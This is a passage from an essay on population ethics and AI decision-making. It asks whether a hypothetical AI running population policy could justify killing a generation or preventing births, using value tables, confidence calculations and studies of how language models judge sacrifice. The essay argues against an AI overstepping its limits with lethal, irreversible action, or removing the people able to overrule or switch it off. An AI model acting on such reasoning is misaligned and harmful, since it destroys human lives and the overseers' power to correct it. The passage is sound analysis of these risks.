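The premise that the births make the history worse would also be less dangerous if the AI were unsure how to rank histories. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, argues that systems making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a single objective that ranks every outcome, because Arrhenius's theorems apply to any such objective, whether engineers write it down or the system learns it from people's choices. The theorems are therefore a practical problem for medical systems that allocate scarce treatment and for bureaucracies that follow rigid rules. Someone could build one of the unwelcome conclusions into the machine, but Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while there is so much uncertainty and no political agreement about which to accept.

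He proposes that the AI could instead have a partial ranking, which leaves some outcomes incomparable, or assign probabilities, for example by being 70% sure that one outcome is better than another.

Eckersley also proves that a partial ranking must leave at least two comparisons open to escape a contradiction of this kind. In the mere addition paradox, for example, people want to say that B is better than A+, that A+ is at least as good as A, and that A is better than B. If the AI accepts the two claims about A+ and leaves open only the comparison between A and B, the claims it accepts imply that B is better than A, so that comparison isn't open. To avoid the contradiction by uncertainty alone, the AI must also leave open at least one of the comparisons with A+.

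Such uncertainty would block the argument for lethal measures in some cases. Suppose the AI uses a critical range from 0 to 25. The table gives the value of each history in billions.

| Generation 5's welfare | What happens | Value at level 0 | Value at level 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Growth continues | 2,840 | −4,910 |
| −3 | Growth continues | 2,520 | −5,230 |
| Never born | The AI kills generation 4 halfway through life | 2,800 | −950 |
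| Never born | Generation 4 has no children | 3,000 | −750 |

If generation 5 would be at −1, killing is worse than growth at level 0 but better at level 25, so the AI can't rank them. If generation 5 would be at −3, killing is better at every level from 0 to 25, so a partial ranking can't replace a constraint on killing. It does rank having no children above both killing and growth, whichever forecast is right.

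The AI also needs a way to act when its ranking doesn't determine which option is better. Eckersley lists several possibilities, including doing nothing, asking for human supervision, choosing at random and looking harder for a clearly better option, but he doesn't think any of them is ideal. For an AI that controls a population, choosing at random between growth and massacre would be far worse than asking for human supervision.

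### How sure the AI would have to be

Even on the total view, a small error in the forecast can turn an apparent improvement into a great loss. Suppose the AI forecasts a welfare of −3 for generation 5, but the true figure might be 5. Killing generation 4 halfway through life again deprives its members of 200 billion points. It also prevents lives that would subtract 480 billion points if the forecast is right, but add 800 billion if the true figure is 5. The table compares both ways of stopping generation 5 with letting growth continue, in billions of points.

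| Measure | Forecast of −3 is right | True figure is 5 | Confidence in the forecast needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing generation 4 | +280 | −1,000 | Over 78% |
| Preventing the births | +480 | −800 | Over 62.5% |

The 78% is the possible loss (1,000) divided by the sum of the possible loss and the possible gain (1,280). The AI would need this much confidence even if it had no milder option.

The AI's moral judgement could be wrong as well as its forecast. D'Alessandro notes that our confidence in that judgement can be no greater than our confidence that four things are all true: that the AI's makers chose the right rules, that they succeeded in instilling them, that the AI applies them correctly when it can do so directly, and that it approximates them correctly when a case is too complex. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true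 is about 81%. With 90% confidence in the forecast as well, the figure falls to 73%. If a mistake about the rules would do as much harm as a mistake about the forecast, 73% is too low to justify killing.

D'Alessandro also argues that people should put safety before moral perfection because they can usually reverse a safety measure but can't reverse extinction. At 85% confidence in the forecast, killing generation 4 has an expected gain of 88 billion points. If the AI could instead delay the births harmlessly, learn the true figure and then prevent them only if they would be bad, the expected gain would be 408 billion. Births are irreversible too, so an AI that could neither prevent nor delay them would have a stronger reason to act early. But a pause in births, unlike killing generation 4, would let the AI decide later whether to allow or prevent them.

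If sound arguments for mass killing are rare, one that seems excellent is also more likely to contain a mistake than to be sound. Suppose that killing is the best act in one case in a thousand, and that an AI judges correctly 99% of the time, whether or not killing is best. In a million cases, it would recommend killing correctly 990 times and wrongly 9,990 times, so only about one recommendation in eleven would be right. This is a good reason to give an AI a firm rule against mass killing, and to keep the rule even when nobody can immediately find the flaw in an argument for breaking it.

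### How language models judge sacrifice

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested how six large language models, which are AI systems trained to produce text, judge the sacrifice of some people for others. Each model first rated moral dilemmas alone, scoring from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed each dilemma for six rounds and rated it again.

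Discussing dilemmas in groups made the models more willing to accept directly harming one person to help more people, such as pushing someone to their death to save five. It raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80%. The increase appeared in all six models, though for GPT-4.1 it was significant only in groups of three. Discussion made no significant difference when the harm was less direct, as when someone flips a switch. Human groups shift in the same direction because they become more sensitive to consequences, whereas the models seemed to give moral norms less weight or become more impartial. A government that asked several copies of one model to check each other's decision about a population might therefore make a lethal decision more likely.

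A model's choices also depend on the moral outlook it is told to follow. In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 variations on the trolley problem under each of ten moral outlooks, including utilitarianism, deontology and family loyalty, and collected 3,780 decisions. Models intervened often and stayed fairly close to public opinion when told to follow altruism, fairness or virtue ethics. They departed from it more when told to follow self-interest, the law or loyalty to family. Models designed to reason at length were more decisive, but not always closer to public opinion. These results support Gloor's point that an AI's moral conclusions depend on what its makers ask of it. Ding and colleagues required a yes or no in every case, so they did not test whether a model would refuse to decide.

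A model may also fail to apply a single outlook consistently, even when it can state the outlook's principles clearly. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) asked three fairly small models to reason as deontologists, utilitarians or virtue ethicists about slightly different versions of the same moral problem. The problems set truth against consequences, fairness against efficiency, and emotion against detached reasoning. The researchers turned the answers into logical statements and checked pairs of answers for contradictions. Between almost none and 78% of the pairs were contradictory, depending on the outlook and the problem. Larger models might do better.

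The dilemmas in these three studies concern people who are already alive, or problems such as whether to tell the truth, and none is about how many people should exist. A model that would divert a trolley to save five people might still oppose killing a generation to prevent the next one, and its answers in a study might differ from what it would do with real power.

### Consent and the authority to decide

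Generation 4 agreed to let an AI set population policy, but that doesn't mean they agreed to be killed. An AI might discount their refusal as existence bias, as Metzinger's machine could, but by that reasoning no refusal could count, and asking for consent would be pointless.

A rule requiring consent can favour extinction. D'Alessandro describes an argument that having children is wrong because it imposes serious harms on people who couldn't consent to them beforehand, whereas remaining childless wrongs nobody. He adds that T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which gives weight only to reasonable objections, may not prevent this, because an AI certain of anti-natalism might judge every human objection to it unreasonable. The protection therefore depends on who judges which objections are reasonable, and an AI that wants to override people should not make that judgement.

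The AI could also seek real agreement by persuading people to stop having children. D'Alessandro cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's conclusion that contractualists have no obvious objection to voluntary extinction. But he doubts that the choice would be fully voluntary after a campaign by a superhumanly persuasive machine, and compares it to suicide under social pressure. The machine might also need to convince only a few leaders, who could then coerce everyone else. So an AI that can only give advice is not completely safe, though it is safer than one that can act.

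The question of authority is hardest when an AI could replace people with happier digital minds. In the forum discussion of Knutsson's replacement cases, one commenter distrusted our evolved intuitions, and another wanted to leave existing people at least one galaxy. D'Alessandro reports that Bostrom made a similar suggestion about an AI that could turn all human matter into a substance that produces as much pleasure as possible. Even if pleasure were the only good, Bostrom would set aside a small part of the universe for human beings. If that part held a billionth of all resources, about a billionth of the possible value would be lost, which is a small sacrifice to guard against a moral mistake.

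Bernard Williams, whom D'Alessandro also discusses, would resist replacement even if the calculation were certain. Williams imagines wise and benevolent aliens who know that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. He thinks it would still be right for us to fight back, out of something like loyalty to humanity. People have used loyalty to their own group to excuse terrible treatment of outsiders, so it can't justify everything done in humanity's name. But refusing to be killed is very different from mistreating others, and people don't have to prove that they are the best possible use of resources before defending themselves.

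Any authority the AI has over generation 4 comes from people who can take it back. If a limit on births turns out to be a mistake, they can end the limit or switch off the AI. Killing them would remove everyone entitled to overrule the AI or switch it off, and it's hard to see how they could have given it the power to kill them without saying so. If all 80 billion explicitly and freely agreed to die, the objection from consent would disappear, but people who could all agree to that could also agree to have no children.
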